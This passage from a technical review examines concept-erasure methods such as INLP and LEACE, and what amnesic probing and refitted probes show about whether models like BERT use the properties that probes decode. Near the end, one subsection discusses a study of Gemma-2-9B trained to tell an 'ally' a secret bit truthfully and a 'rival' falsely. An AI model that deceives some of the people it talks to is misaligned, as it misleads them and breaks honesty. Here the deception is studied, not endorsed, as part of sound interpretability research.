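An example from Belrose and colleagues has two coordinates. The first coordinate, h₁, and the property z are each +1 or −1 at random, independently of each other. The second coordinate is their sum, h₂ = h₁ + z. A linear probe with direction (−1, 1) computes h₂ − h₁, which always equals z. The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so δ points along the second coordinate. The table shows where each edit moves the four possible activations.

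| Edit | (1, 2), z = +1 | (−1, 0), z = +1 | (1, 0), z = −1 | (−1, −2), z = −1 | Best new linear probe | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (1.5, 1.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−1.5, −1.5) | 75% | 0.5 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 50% | 3 |
| Mean projection | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 50% | 2 |
| LEACE | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 50% | 1 |

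After one round of INLP, a new probe with its threshold at 1 still classifies three of the four activations correctly. The second round erases z but also removes h₁, which contained no information about z. Mean projection keeps h₁ and sets h₂ to zero. RLACE with k = 1 has the same solution, since no other single projection makes the means equal. LEACE changes the activations less because it replaces h₂ with the best estimate of h₂ from h₁.

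Razdan and Balamurugan's experiments showed a similar pattern. Average accuracy fell slowly as INLP removed more directions, from .829 after one to .758 after four and .669 after twenty. LEACE lowered it to .663 by removing one direction, with about a seventh of the squared change. Removing twenty random directions left accuracy at .891.

### What a failed refit certifies

A refitted probe's failure is evidence about one family of probes, at one layer, on one distribution of inputs. The family matters most. After INLP reduced linear probes on the GloVe vectors to chance, a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which is also nonlinear and classifies a word by its distance from training examples, scored at chance on the same vectors. If Ravfogel and colleagues had tried only the support vector machine, they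 could have concluded that INLP had removed the nonlinear information too.

A property can be perfectly decodable even when its class means are equal. For example, if an activation has two values, each +1 or −1 at random, and the property holds exactly when their signs match, both class means are (0, 0). LEACE then changes nothing, and a nonlinear layer can still recover the property. Belrose and colleagues therefore require a family of probes to be expressive enough relative to the model before they infer from its failure that the model cannot use the property. With linear probes, this inference is reasonable when the edited activation goes straight into a final linear layer. It is much less secure at layer 3 of BERT, because nine nonlinear layers follow.

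A property erased at one layer can become linearly decodable again at a later one. To remove it from a whole network, Belrose and colleagues therefore fit a new eraser at every layer, each on activations that the earlier erasers have already changed.

The result also depends on the distribution the probe is trained on. Suppose that being a woman raises some coordinate among nurses and lowers it equally among surgeons, and that each gender has as many nurses as surgeons. Women and men then have the same mean over the whole dataset, but a probe trained only on nurses can predict gender. Ravfogel and colleagues recognised this problem when they introduced INLP, and for some experiments they trained each round's probe on a single, randomly chosen profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly distinguishes erasure over the whole dataset from erasure within each value of the task label.

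Even when new data come from the same distribution, an erasure that is exact on the training data may be incomplete on the new data. LEACE equalises the class means in the sample it was fitted to, and those are only estimates of the true means. If the true difference is (1, 0) but the sample gives (1, 0.5), mean projection deletes the direction (1, 0.5). This removes the whole difference between the means in the sample, but on new inputs the class means still differ by (0.2, −0.4), about 45% of the original distance, which a new probe can learn. Razdan and Balamurugan had 200 activations for each combination of model and trait. They fitted the eraser on 120, trained the probe on 40 and tested it on the other 40. With between 1,536 and 4,096 dimensions, 120 activations give a noisy estimate of δ, which probably explains much of the gap between .663 and chance.

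The result can also depend on how the probe is scored, because the theorem covers convex losses and accuracy is not one. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 in one class, while in the other it is −1 two thirds of the time and 2 otherwise. Both means are 0, so no linear probe can beat a constant prediction on cross-entropy. But a threshold at −0.5 classifies 83% of cases correctly if the classes are equally common. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that AUROC can also be above chance after erasure. In this example it is 0.67 for a probe that reverses the coordinate's sign.

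None of this is direct evidence of whether the model uses the property. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) probed 11 language models for whether an answer was correct. Erasing the relevant subspace reduced detection to chance, and they concluded that the subspace is necessary. Their result shows that their probes need it to detect correctness, but leaves open whether the models need it. Their steering experiment is better evidence that the models do. Adding the direction to the activations of one model, Qwen2-7B, shifted its hallucination rate by 9.1 percentage points.

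### Nonlinear erasure

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) extends RLACE's game to stronger, nonlinear classifiers. A kernel method in effect expands an activation into a longer list of features, such as products of its coordinates, and fits a linear classifier to the list. In the example of the matching signs, the product h₁h₂ would reveal the property. Ravfogel and colleagues ran the game on the expanded features, then trained a small network to produce vectors in the original activation space whose expanded features resembled the neutralised ones.

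With only linear erasure, a kernel classifier could identify gender with over 99% accuracy. The kernel-based game protected the vectors against classifiers with the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels could still recover gender. Ravfogel and colleagues called exhaustive nonlinear erasure an open problem. Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no tractable edit can hide a property from every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an activation could contain the property in encrypted form, and an erasure method would have to find it before removing it.

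Later methods try to match the classes' entire distributions instead of defeating a chosen classifier. This does not automatically remove linearly decodable information. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) found in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* that their matching objective did not explicitly force the class means to be equal, so they first apply a version of LEACE.

Simai and colleagues use an autoencoder whose encoder turns the activation into a code of 512 numbers. The decoder is trained to rebuild the activation from this code and the true value of the property. Because the decoder receives the property separately, the code does not need to contain it, and training penalises any statistical dependence between the two. They prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is fully independent of the property, the code keeps all the other information in the activation. The proof assumes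 that this other information is itself independent of the property. Gender and profession are not independent, but in their simulations moderate violations of this assumption did only moderate damage.

They then tested the codes with three kinds of newly trained nonlinear probe. The first row below uses BERT's representations of biographies. The other two rows use its representations of tweets, where the property is whether the tweet is written in African-American or Standard American English.

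| Property and dataset | Neural network | RBF-SVM | Nearest neighbours | Always guessing the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, biographies | 55.6% | 54.3% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| Dialect, tweets labelled for mentions | 52.9% | 56.0% | 57.3% | 50.1% |
| Dialect, tweets labelled for sentiment | 64.1% | 63.8% | 62.4% | 63.1% |

These results are strong, especially as probes could still predict profession from the biography codes with 73–75% accuracy, but the erasure is incomplete. On two of the three datasets, the nearest-neighbour probe recovered more of the erased property than the neural network did, so testing with networks alone would have understated what remained. A direct statistical test on the tweets found no dependence in any of 20 samples of 1,000 codes, but with samples of 5,000 it found dependence in 13 of 20 on one dataset and 10 of 20 on the other.

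The autoencoder has a more practical drawback for testing what a model uses. It produces a code of 512 numbers, but the model's later layers take an activation as input. To turn the code back into an activation, the decoder needs a value for the property, so the property is set instead of deleted. Reconstruction errors also affect the model more than they affect a probe. When Simai and colleagues replaced the final-layer activations of Qwen2.5-7B with decoded ones at every step, the perplexity of its text (a measure of how improbable the text is under the unmodified model) rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Encoding and decoding without changing the property did similar damage. LEACE and the other linear methods return a vector in the original space, usually close to the original activation, so they are easier to combine with a run of the unchanged model.

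## Amnesic probing: erase the property, then run the unchanged model

Amnesic probing uses a linear eraser to remove a property from a model's activations, then runs the unchanged model on the result. Elazar and colleagues developed it to find out which grammatical properties BERT relies on when it predicts words. They tested six: coarse part of speech (12 tags, such as noun or verb), fine part of speech (45 tags), dependency label (41 kinds of grammatical relation, such as subject), type of named entity, whether a word begins a phrase, and whether it ends one. In the main experiment, they edit the activation after BERT's last layer and pass it to the word-prediction layer, which gives every word in the vocabulary a probability.

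| Step | What the researchers train | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the property with INLP | A new linear probe in every round | BERT |
| Main test: predict words from the edited activations | Nothing | All of BERT |
| Random control: delete as many random directions instead | Nothing | All of BERT |
| Label control: add the erased labels as extra input | The word-prediction layer, and 32 numbers to stand for each label | The layers below |
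| Recovery test: look for the property at later layers | A new probe at each later layer | All of BERT |

Refitted probes decide how many directions INLP deletes, but in the main test nothing adapts to the deletion.

### What BERT lost

In the first experiments, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so the task was close to copying. It got 94.1% of words right before any edit (94.0% on the data for the last three properties).

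| Property | Probe accuracy before erasure (majority guess) | Directions deleted | Word prediction after erasure | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
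| Phrase start | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Phrase end | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Coarse part of speech gives the clearest positive result. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while deleting 264 random directions lowered it by fewer than five. Phrase starts are the clearest negative case, since a probe could decode them well but erasing them raised accuracy very slightly.

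Elazar and colleagues argued from such a null result that a property contributes little to the model's strategy, though they suggested that BERT might use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. Barez and colleagues, whose survey Elazar co-wrote, are more cautious, because redundant representations or other pathways may preserve the behaviour. After the last layer there are no other pathways, because the word-prediction layer receives only the edited activation. But this layer may still use phrase starts in a form that linear probes cannot find.

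The dependency result is much weaker than it looks, because deleting 738 directions, even random ones, leaves only 30 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and word prediction collapses whatever those directions contained. The erasure did five points worse than the random control, but both left the model barely able to predict words. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the predicted word hidden, INLP's count of deleted directions reached 820, more than the 768 that exist, and the erasure and the control both scored exactly 4.67%. Elazar and colleagues still listed dependency labels among the properties that matter for word prediction, which these figures can't support.

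Elazar and colleagues also reported that probe accuracy does not correlate with the damage from erasure. Six properties are weak evidence for a general claim, and the number of directions deleted could also explain the damage. Ranking the properties by directions deleted gives exactly the same order as ranking them by points lost, both with the word visible and with it hidden. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance because the erasures differ so much in size.

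The experiments with hidden words, which are closer to how BERT was trained, provide better evidence about part of speech. Accuracy started at 57.0% and fell to 33.3% after erasure of the coarse tags, against 54.6% for random directions. The loss fell mostly on function words:

| Hidden word | Before | Coarse part of speech erased | Random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 78.0% | 4.3% | 72.9% |
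| Determiner | 82.3% | 16.6% | 83.5% |
| Verb | 46.7% | 35.0% | 44.9% |
| Noun | 42.9% | 34.3% | 38.9% |

After the erasure, BERT also made the kind of mistake expected of a model that had lost information about word categories. In the sentences Elazar and colleagues inspected, its prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" and from "a" to "final". Across 12,700 places where the right answer was a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after it. Harding's test of use requires the output to get worse in an expected way, and these errors come closer to meeting it than a fall in overall accuracy does.

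### Handing back the labels

Elazar and colleagues use the label control to check whether an erasure removed more than its target. When the word was visible, accuracy recovered to 97.3% for coarse part of speech, 92.7% for fine part of speech and 73.8% for dependency labels.

These figures are a version of R with an extra input, so they would be the same even if BERT's original word-prediction layer never used the property.

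For fine part of speech, accuracy rose from 12.3% to 92.7% with the new layer. Unlike the old layer, the new one had the labels and could adapt to a space that had lost up to 585 dimensions. Random deletion on that scale lowered accuracy by 38 points, and retraining might well recover much of that loss too. Separating the two contributions would also require retraining the layer on the edited activations without the labels.

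The original 94.1% is also too low a benchmark, because accuracy rose by three to four points when Elazar and colleagues gave the labels to a retrained layer without erasing anything. Compared with the resulting 97–98%, accuracy still recovers almost fully for coarse part of speech but falls about five points short for fine part of speech.

Failure to recover is more informative than recovery. After dependency labels were erased, even a retrained layer that was given the correct label stayed more than 20 points below the original, or 37 points below it when the word was hidden. The erasure had clearly destroyed other information that the task needs.

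### Erasing at earlier layers

To see how far later layers could restore an erased property, Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech after one layer at a time, ran the rest of BERT unchanged, and trained new probes on every later layer. With the word visible, much of the property came back. Later probes scored only 6 to 13 points below their usual accuracy after an erasure in any of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points below it after an erasure in a higher layer. With the word hidden, early erasures had a more lasting effect. After an erasure at layer 2, the best later probe scored 42.1% and the worst 32.7%, barely better than always guessing the most common class. Occasionally, though, a later probe scored higher than it had before the erasure.

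The effects on word prediction followed a similar pattern. With the word visible, erasing coarse part of speech did the most harm at layer 11, where accuracy fell by 41 points, although probes could decode the property with over 80% accuracy at every layer. With the word hidden, the harm peaked around layer 3 and again at layer 12. The result for visible words contradicted an influential view of BERT as a pipeline that handles part of speech in its early layers. That view was based on where probes decode the property best.

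### A task that cannot be done without the property

General word prediction may not require phrase boundaries. If erasing them does no harm, either BERT does not use them or the eraser missed the encoding it uses, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. Lasri and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by choosing a task that requires the property they studied. On sentences from Wikipedia, BERT had to prefer the verb form that agrees with the subject. This can't be done reliably without grammatical number, and BERT was already known to do it well, so they could assume that BERT uses number and test which encoding it uses, and where. A null result is then evidence against the probe's encoding or the chosen position, not against BERT's use of number.

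They trained separate erasers for nouns, visible verbs, the gap where the verb belongs, and a mix of nouns and verbs. They then erased grammatical number at either the subject noun or the gap, one layer at a time, and left the rest of BERT unchanged.

| Layer | Points lost, number erased at the noun | Points lost, number erased at the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 5 | 29 | 0 |
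| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Deleting the same number of random directions at these layers never lowered agreement accuracy by more than a point. Information about number evidently moves from the noun to the gap during the first eight layers, and from layer 9 on BERT increasingly depends on the information at the gap. Results from new probes at the gap were consistent with this, since agreement suffered where later layers failed to restore the lost information.

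Erasing number at layer 8 lowers performance by four points when done at the noun and has no effect at the gap. The task requires number, so a researcher who tested only this layer would be wrong to conclude that BERT hardly uses it. By layer 8, BERT can get number from more than one place, or from nonlinear information that the erasure leaves behind.

To trace how the information reaches the gap, Lasri and colleagues blocked attention, which passes information between positions. Blocking it in any single layer made practically no difference. Blocking attention from the gap to the noun across layers 6 to 10 lowered performance by only about 10 points, but blocking attention from every position to the noun across layers 2 to 8 lowered it by up to 40. Most of the information therefore reaches the gap through other words.

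Their probes also showed that the model encodes number differently for nouns and verbs. The probe directions for the two were roughly opposite in the first six layers and close to perpendicular later. Ambiguous words may explain part of the early pattern, since a form like "hit" is singular as a noun and plural as a verb. The verb eraser did not harm nouns, as it would have if the two directions had been exact opposites, because deleting a direction also deletes its opposite. The noun eraser did no harm at the gap either.

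This cross-test is a more demanding control than deleting random directions, because the deleted directions do encode something, though not at that position. It also distinguishes decodability from use within a single property. A linear probe trained on nouns and verbs together could decode number from both almost perfectly, but the eraser built from such probes had little effect at the gap. BERT need not use a direction for any particular kind of word just because a probe can use it to decode number from every kind.

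More recent work on agreement raises a difficulty for deletion. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders to study Pythia-70m, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. They took matched sentences such as "The man that the dog sees" and "The men that the dog sees", and gave a feature of the subject noun the value it had in the other sentence. Nearly all the features that affected the verb were high for plural nouns and low for singular ones. They conclude that these models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default. In Pythia, changing the strongest feature from its plural to its singular value closed 64% of the gap in verb preference, but changing it from singular to plural closed only 21%. Gemma showed the same imbalance, but Llama's main feature showed the reverse.

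If the singular is just the absence of a plural mark, deleting the mark makes the subject singular rather than leaving the model undecided between "opens" and "open". Accuracy would then collapse for plural subjects but hold up for singular ones, and the average would hide this difference. Pythia also marked plural nouns with some features that had no effect on the verb, so the gap between decodable and used encodings is not unique to BERT.

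### The same test with smaller erasures

INLP was the standard eraser when these BERT studies appeared, but its results are now of historical interest. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the test for three of the original properties. Mean projection and LEACE needed to remove only one direction per label: 41 for dependency labels, 45 for fine part of speech and 12 for coarse. The table gives word prediction accuracy with the word visible and, in brackets, the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy without an edit is 94.1%.

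| Erasure | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 7.1% (12.3%) | 12.3% (56.5%) | 61.9% (89.7%) |
| INLP, rerun | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

In the rerun, INLP failed the random control for two of the three properties. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues rightly conclude that its results for those two cannot establish a causal link, but the control was also unfair to INLP. For dependency labels, the control deleted 779 random directions, enough to remove all 768 dimensions, while INLP's own directions overlapped and left about 110 dimensions in the activations. For fine part of speech, INLP needed 765 directions instead of the original 585, and that change alone lowered the control from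 56.5% to 4.9%. The random control stops being informative when an erasure approaches the size of the whole space.

Mean projection and LEACE have the opposite problem. Deleting a dozen random directions out of 768 barely changes an activation, so almost any targeted edit will do more harm. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when an edit leaves an activation's direction unchanged. It was 0.96 or higher for the random deletions, but between 0.80 and 0.95 for the real erasures. The fairest of their comparisons is INLP on coarse part of speech, where the similarity was 0.80 for the erasure and 0.83 for the control. The erasure lowered performance by 21 points and the control by four.

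The rerun changes the earlier conclusions in three ways. It gives the first real evidence that the model uses dependency labels, because erasing them now lowers performance by 7 to 15 points in a model that otherwise still works. Erasing fine part of speech now does the most damage. Coarse part of speech still matters, but the drop from erasing it shrinks from 32 points to between 4 and 7, so most of the original drop came from removing directions that did not need to be removed to defeat a linear probe. Experiments with the word hidden gave the same ranking. These results come from a single reported run of each experiment, though Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say that repeated runs of some of them gave similar results.

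They could not obtain the data for named entities and phrase boundaries, but the null result for phrase boundaries would probably hold under mean projection too. To stop every linear probe from recovering a property, an erasure has to remove the difference between the class means. The 36 directions INLP removed for phrase starts must therefore have covered, at least nearly, the one that mean projection would remove.

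The smaller drops measure BERT's reliance on the average differences between word categories, not how well it does without knowing a word's part of speech. After LEACE, BERT still named 90.2% of the visible words correctly. A word's identity usually determines its part of speech, so most of that information must still have been in the activations, even though a new linear probe scored only 25.9%. The word-prediction layer could still use this information because it picks the highest-scoring word, which is not a linear operation. *LEACE* mentions a related leak, in which a second classifier recovers an erased property from the output probabilities of a linear one.

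The choice of eraser can also change where a property seems to matter. The experiments in *LEACE* erased part of speech from one BERT layer at a time, again with the word visible. LEACE had only mild effects up to layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11, where harm also peaked in the original study. INLP did the most harm at layer 6, but it removed 360 dimensions there, while LEACE removed only 17.

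Because LEACE changes a model's representations so little, the same paper could erase part of speech at every layer of much larger models and still get usable text predictions from some of them. It measured prediction quality by the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, where fewer is better.

| Erasure at every layer | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
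| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| SAL, an eraser that ignores correlations between coordinates | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |
| Prediction from word-piece frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

The paper calls this strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech, and adds that SAL alone would have exaggerated the effect. The LLaMA figures support that reading. Pythia 12B, however, does worse after LEACE than a predictor that ignores context. Missing information alone cannot explain this, because a model that had learned to work without part of speech could do as well as that predictor by predicting from word-piece frequencies. Part of the damage must come from how Pythia's unchanged layers respond to activations unlike those in training.

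## Why a model can be unharmed: surviving copies and later repair

When an ablation leaves a model's answers unchanged, the model may not use what the researcher deleted. But the edited activation may also contain a second copy of the property, or later layers may restore it. New probes help distinguish these last two cases. If a probe refitted at the edited layer succeeds, a copy survived the edit. If it fails but a new probe succeeds at a later layer, as happened with part of speech in BERT, the later layers recovered the property from information the refitted probe could not decode.

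### Deleting one direction from small networks

Jiang used the two-coordinate example to explain results from real networks trained on three tasks whose answers are easy to compute. In Parity, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs, after each symbol, whether the number of ones so far is odd. In S3, each symbol either swaps two of three objects or rotates all three, and the network outputs the resulting arrangement, which is one of six. In Dyck-2, the network reads two types of bracket and outputs how many are still open, up to ten.

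Jiang trained five kinds of network on each task: a transformer (the design BERT uses), two older recurrent networks called LSTM and GRU, and two newer designs, Mamba and Mamba-2, that also update a running state as they read. Each network had four layers and activations of 128 numbers. Jiang trained each kind four times per task, for a total of 60 runs.

The probed property in these experiments is the correct answer itself. Nothing can report parity without having parity in some form, so the experiments cannot reveal whether a network needs the property. They can reveal whether it needs a particular encoding of the property at a particular layer. Jiang measured harm as

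relative loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

which is 0% for an unharmed network and 100% for one reduced to guessing.

After Jiang deleted a probe's direction and trained a new probe, accuracy was within 0.02 of its original value in 58 of the 60 runs. Both exceptions were Mamba runs on Parity, and accuracy changed much in only one of them. For tasks with more than two answers, a probe uses several directions, and new probes recovered the accuracy even when Jiang deleted all those directions.

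The effect on the networks' own answers varied more. On Dyck-2, deleting one direction reduced accuracy by close to a third. On Parity and S3, the relative loss never exceeded 4.9%, even on strings three times as long as those in training. That upper limit is somewhat uncertain, because an appendix lists Parity losses of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer after what appears to be the same edit, and the paper does not explain the difference. Still, someone who saw only the small losses might have concluded that these networks do not use the parity that the probe found.

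Jiang found two further ways an ablation can look harmless. One is to standardise activations before training a probe, so that every coordinate has the same spread. Converting the probe's direction back to the original scale then gives extra weight to coordinates that barely vary. In a larger, pretrained Mamba that Jiang fine-tuned on Parity, activations varied no more along the resulting direction than along a random one. Deleting that direction reduced performance by 0.02%, but it also hardly changed the activations.

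The result also depends on the choice of layer. On Dyck-2, probes reached 100% at two to four consecutive layers, so the "best" layer depended on how the software broke ties. For the small Mamba, the software picked the third layer in two runs, where the deletion lowered performance by 12–14%, and the fourth in the other two, where it did not lower performance. Averaging the four runs would have made this difference look like variation between networks.

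In the pretrained models, deleting a direction also did not do the most harm at the layer where bracket depth was easiest to decode. Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer, encoded bracket depth most clearly in its last layer, but deletion did the most harm at the eighth (30%, against 19% at the last). The difference was larger in the 24-layer Mamba-130M, where deletion caused a loss of 46% at layer 20 but only 0.7% at the last layer, even though a probe scored 99% there. The peak losses varied by about 20 points between runs.

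### Deleting directions until little is left

Jiang then used INLP to delete up to 100 directions per run, stopping earlier if a newly trained probe did no better than chance. As a control, Jiang deleted the same number of random directions. The table shows averages over four runs for the two tasks on which a single deletion had seemed harmless. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on Parity and 17% on S3.

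| Task and network | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy | Relative loss | Loss from random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 66% | 95% | 0.1% |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 51% | 46% | 0% |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 52% | 97% | 0% |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 86% | 97% | 0% |
| Parity, GRU | 100 | 65% | 78% | 2.4% |
| S3, transformer | 96 | 19% | 97% | 3.9% |
| S3, Mamba | 97 | 22% | 97% | 1.0% |
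| S3, Mamba-2 | 77 | 18% | 98% | 2.1% |
| S3, LSTM | 100 | 56% | 93% | 0% |
| S3, GRU | 100 | 35% | 85% | 2.8% |

In nine of the ten rows, the loss is between 78% and 98%. Jiang concludes that the earlier near-zero losses came from the method, which is clearly right. Jiang also concludes that these encodings are "load-bearing", but that claim needs some care because of where Jiang ablated the model.

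Apart from some GRU runs, the Parity and S3 deletions come after the network's last layer. All that remains is a normalisation step, which divides the activation by its size s(h), and an output head. If the head is linear, as output heads usually are, a Parity network answers "odd" when

u·h / s(h) + b > 0, or equivalently u·h + b·s(h) > 0

Here u is the difference between the head's weights for "odd" and "even", and b is the difference between its constants. Without the term b·s(h), this is exactly a linear probe. So once no linear probe can beat guessing, the network can't either, unless the size of the activation helps to reveal the answer. The large losses for Mamba-2, where the erasures were complete, follow almost automatically from this. They confirm that the edit worked but give little evidence about how the network computes parity.

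The same formula shows that needing a property is different from depending on one direction. Deleting u alone would set u·h to zero for every string, and the network would lose nearly everything it can use. A network with a two-way linear head therefore always depends heavily on one direction. The small losses on Parity mean that the probe's direction was not close enough to u for deleting it to matter, although both directions separate odd from even almost perfectly. The transformer encoded Parity so redundantly that it lost only 52% on average after 32 deletions, with very large differences between runs.

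The random control is also easier to pass on Parity than it looks. Deleting 100 random directions out of 128 leaves, on average, 28/128 or about 22% of the squared length of any given direction. A few directions account for most of the variance in these last-layer Parity activations, so the weakened signal probably still has the right sign, and the normalisation step scales it back up. INLP's deletions do not leave a fixed share of every direction. The control shows that the number of deleted directions does not explain the loss, but it is weaker evidence on whether the targeted directions contained only parity.

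Dyck-2 provides better evidence about reliance, because there the deletions come after the first, second or third layer and the rest of the network still has to process the result. INLP reached its limit of 100 directions in every run, and deleting that many random directions was itself destructive, costing 31–64%. At 32 directions the comparison is fairer:

| Dyck-2, 32 directions deleted | Relative loss, INLP | Relative loss, random |
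|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 83% | 4% |
| Mamba | 56% | 3% |
| Mamba-2 | 67% | 1% |
| LSTM | 57% | 28% |
| GRU | 73% | 14% |

The first three networks clearly depend on the directions that INLP found. For the LSTM and GRU the case is weaker, as Jiang acknowledges.

The pretrained models, which have 768 numbers per activation, were even more redundant. With deletion limited to 256 directions, the refitted probe fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. On Parity, the relative loss was 71% for Pythia-160M and 89% for Mamba-130M, against 2.4% and 1.3% for random deletion. These losses varied widely across four runs, with standard deviations of 35 points for Pythia and 19 for Mamba. On Dyck-2, random deletion alone caused a 42% loss in Pythia. Jiang treats the losses from these partial erasures as a lower bound on the loss from complete erasure. This is plausible, but it assumes that deleting more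 directions can only do more harm and that all the harm comes from losing the property.

### Two exceptions

In the Parity LSTM, a new probe could still read parity with 86% accuracy after 100 deletions, but the network had lost 97% of its relative accuracy and was right only about 52% of the time. Because parity is also the output the network is meant to give, a retrained output head would recover most of the performance, though the original head could do almost nothing with the same activations. The deletions may have removed what lay along u, or moved nearly all the remaining values to one side of the head's threshold. Either way, this network depended on the deleted directions, and the result doesn't show what would happen if parity were unavailable.

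One of the four Mamba runs on Parity had the opposite result. Removing only 23 directions with INLP brought a new probe down to 51.4%, and the network's performance did not drop. Jiang describes this as the only case in the small networks where complete erasure caused no loss. No later layer could have repaired the damage, because none followed. By the formula above, a linear head could still answer correctly if odd and even strings produced activations of different sizes, since s(h) is not a linear function of h. The new probe may also have missed a faint linear trace that the head could use. A nonlinear probe trained on the same edited activations would help decide between these explanations.

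The run shows that a linear probe can fail even one step before the output while the model still performs perfectly. Four runs per network are too few to conclude that this is specific to Mamba, and Jiang does not draw that conclusion.

### What refitting can decide

Jiang argues that if a refitted probe recovers, neither a large loss nor a near-zero one establishes whether the network needed the property. The near-zero losses on Parity and S3 support this, and training one extra probe is an easy way to avoid misreading them. For large losses, the claim holds only if "needed" refers to the property rather than the deleted directions, because the LSTM depended on those directions however well a new probe did. A failed refit doesn't show whether the network needed the property either, because the exceptional Mamba run evidently used other information, so refitting is more useful for ruling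 out an inference than for supporting one.

The rule also needs a threshold, which is hard to apply when recovery is partial. In 12 of the 15 combinations of task and network, at least one run reached the 100-direction limit before its new probe fell to chance. Strictly, Jiang's premise fails in those runs, but the paper counts most of them as evidence that the network uses the encodings. They support that conclusion if "encoding" means the particular directions deleted. Jiang reports the new probe's accuracy next to every loss, so readers can judge how complete each erasure was.

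### A null result that its author declined to interpret

*The Truth Was Never Gone* applies such a rule to its own findings. Its experiments used Gemma-2-9B, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to report a secret bit, stated in the prompt, truthfully to an "ally" and falsely to a "rival". Deleting the direction that encoded the bit, or up to eight directions, left the answers to allies essentially unchanged. They were 100% correct after every deletion but one, and 99.8% correct after that one.

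The paper specified in advance that such a result would count as evidence only if a new probe could no longer recover the bit. It measured recovery as the larger of the probe's AUROC and one minus the AUROC, and set a tolerance of 0.600. It also calculated a stricter threshold of about 0.58, the 95th percentile of scores from probes trained on shuffled labels.

Two of the eight ablations at two layers met the looser threshold, by margins of 0.0004 and 0.009, and none met the stricter one. The bit was slightly more decodable after deleting eight directions than after deleting four, which suggests a good deal of noise. The paper calls the result "uninterpretable rather than negative".

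This may be a little too strict for the two ablations that came close. Later layers could not have produced the right answer every time from a signal that ranks cases barely better than chance, so if the new probe found all that was left, the model must have had another source. But the probe learned from only 420 activations of 3,584 numbers each, and it could easily have missed part of the remaining signal. Too few examples had already weakened the erasure itself. When INLP was fitted to fewer activations than there were dimensions, deleting two directions at layer 32 left a score of 0.727. With 4,000 activations, deleting two left a score of 0.600.

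Replacing the whole activation with one from another prompt did flip the model's answers, so something at that position influences them. But that edit replaces everything at the position, so it can't show that the bit is responsible. Even if the bit had been completely erased there, later attention layers could have copied it from the prompt again.

### A property that returned within one attention step

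Such a return happened very quickly in AION-1, a model trained on data from large sky surveys. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied how it estimates a galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light that indicates distance. A readout trained on the model's activations reached an R² (the share of variation that a prediction explains) of 0.869 from brightness measurements alone. A second readout reached 0.931 with images added.

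Zhang and colleagues measured how spread out a galaxy is in its image by how much of its light falls outside a small central aperture. To check that this matters, they replaced every image with a compact spot of equal brightness. R² fell to 0.556 overall and to 0.309 for the most extended galaxies, whose true shapes differ most from the spot.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for extent in the first of the model's 12 blocks, which has 12 attention heads. A probe on Head 1 predicted extent best, with an R² of 0.767. But setting that head's output to zero lowered the redshift R² by only 0.0005, and a new probe on the other eleven heads still predicted extent with an R² of 0.771. To check that this wasn't an artefact of using zeros, they also replaced each galaxy's Head 1 output with that of another galaxy at the same redshift but with a very different extent. The predictions again hardly changed.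 Head 3 encoded extent worst of the twelve, yet zeroing it lowered the redshift R² by 0.052, most of the benefit that images provide.

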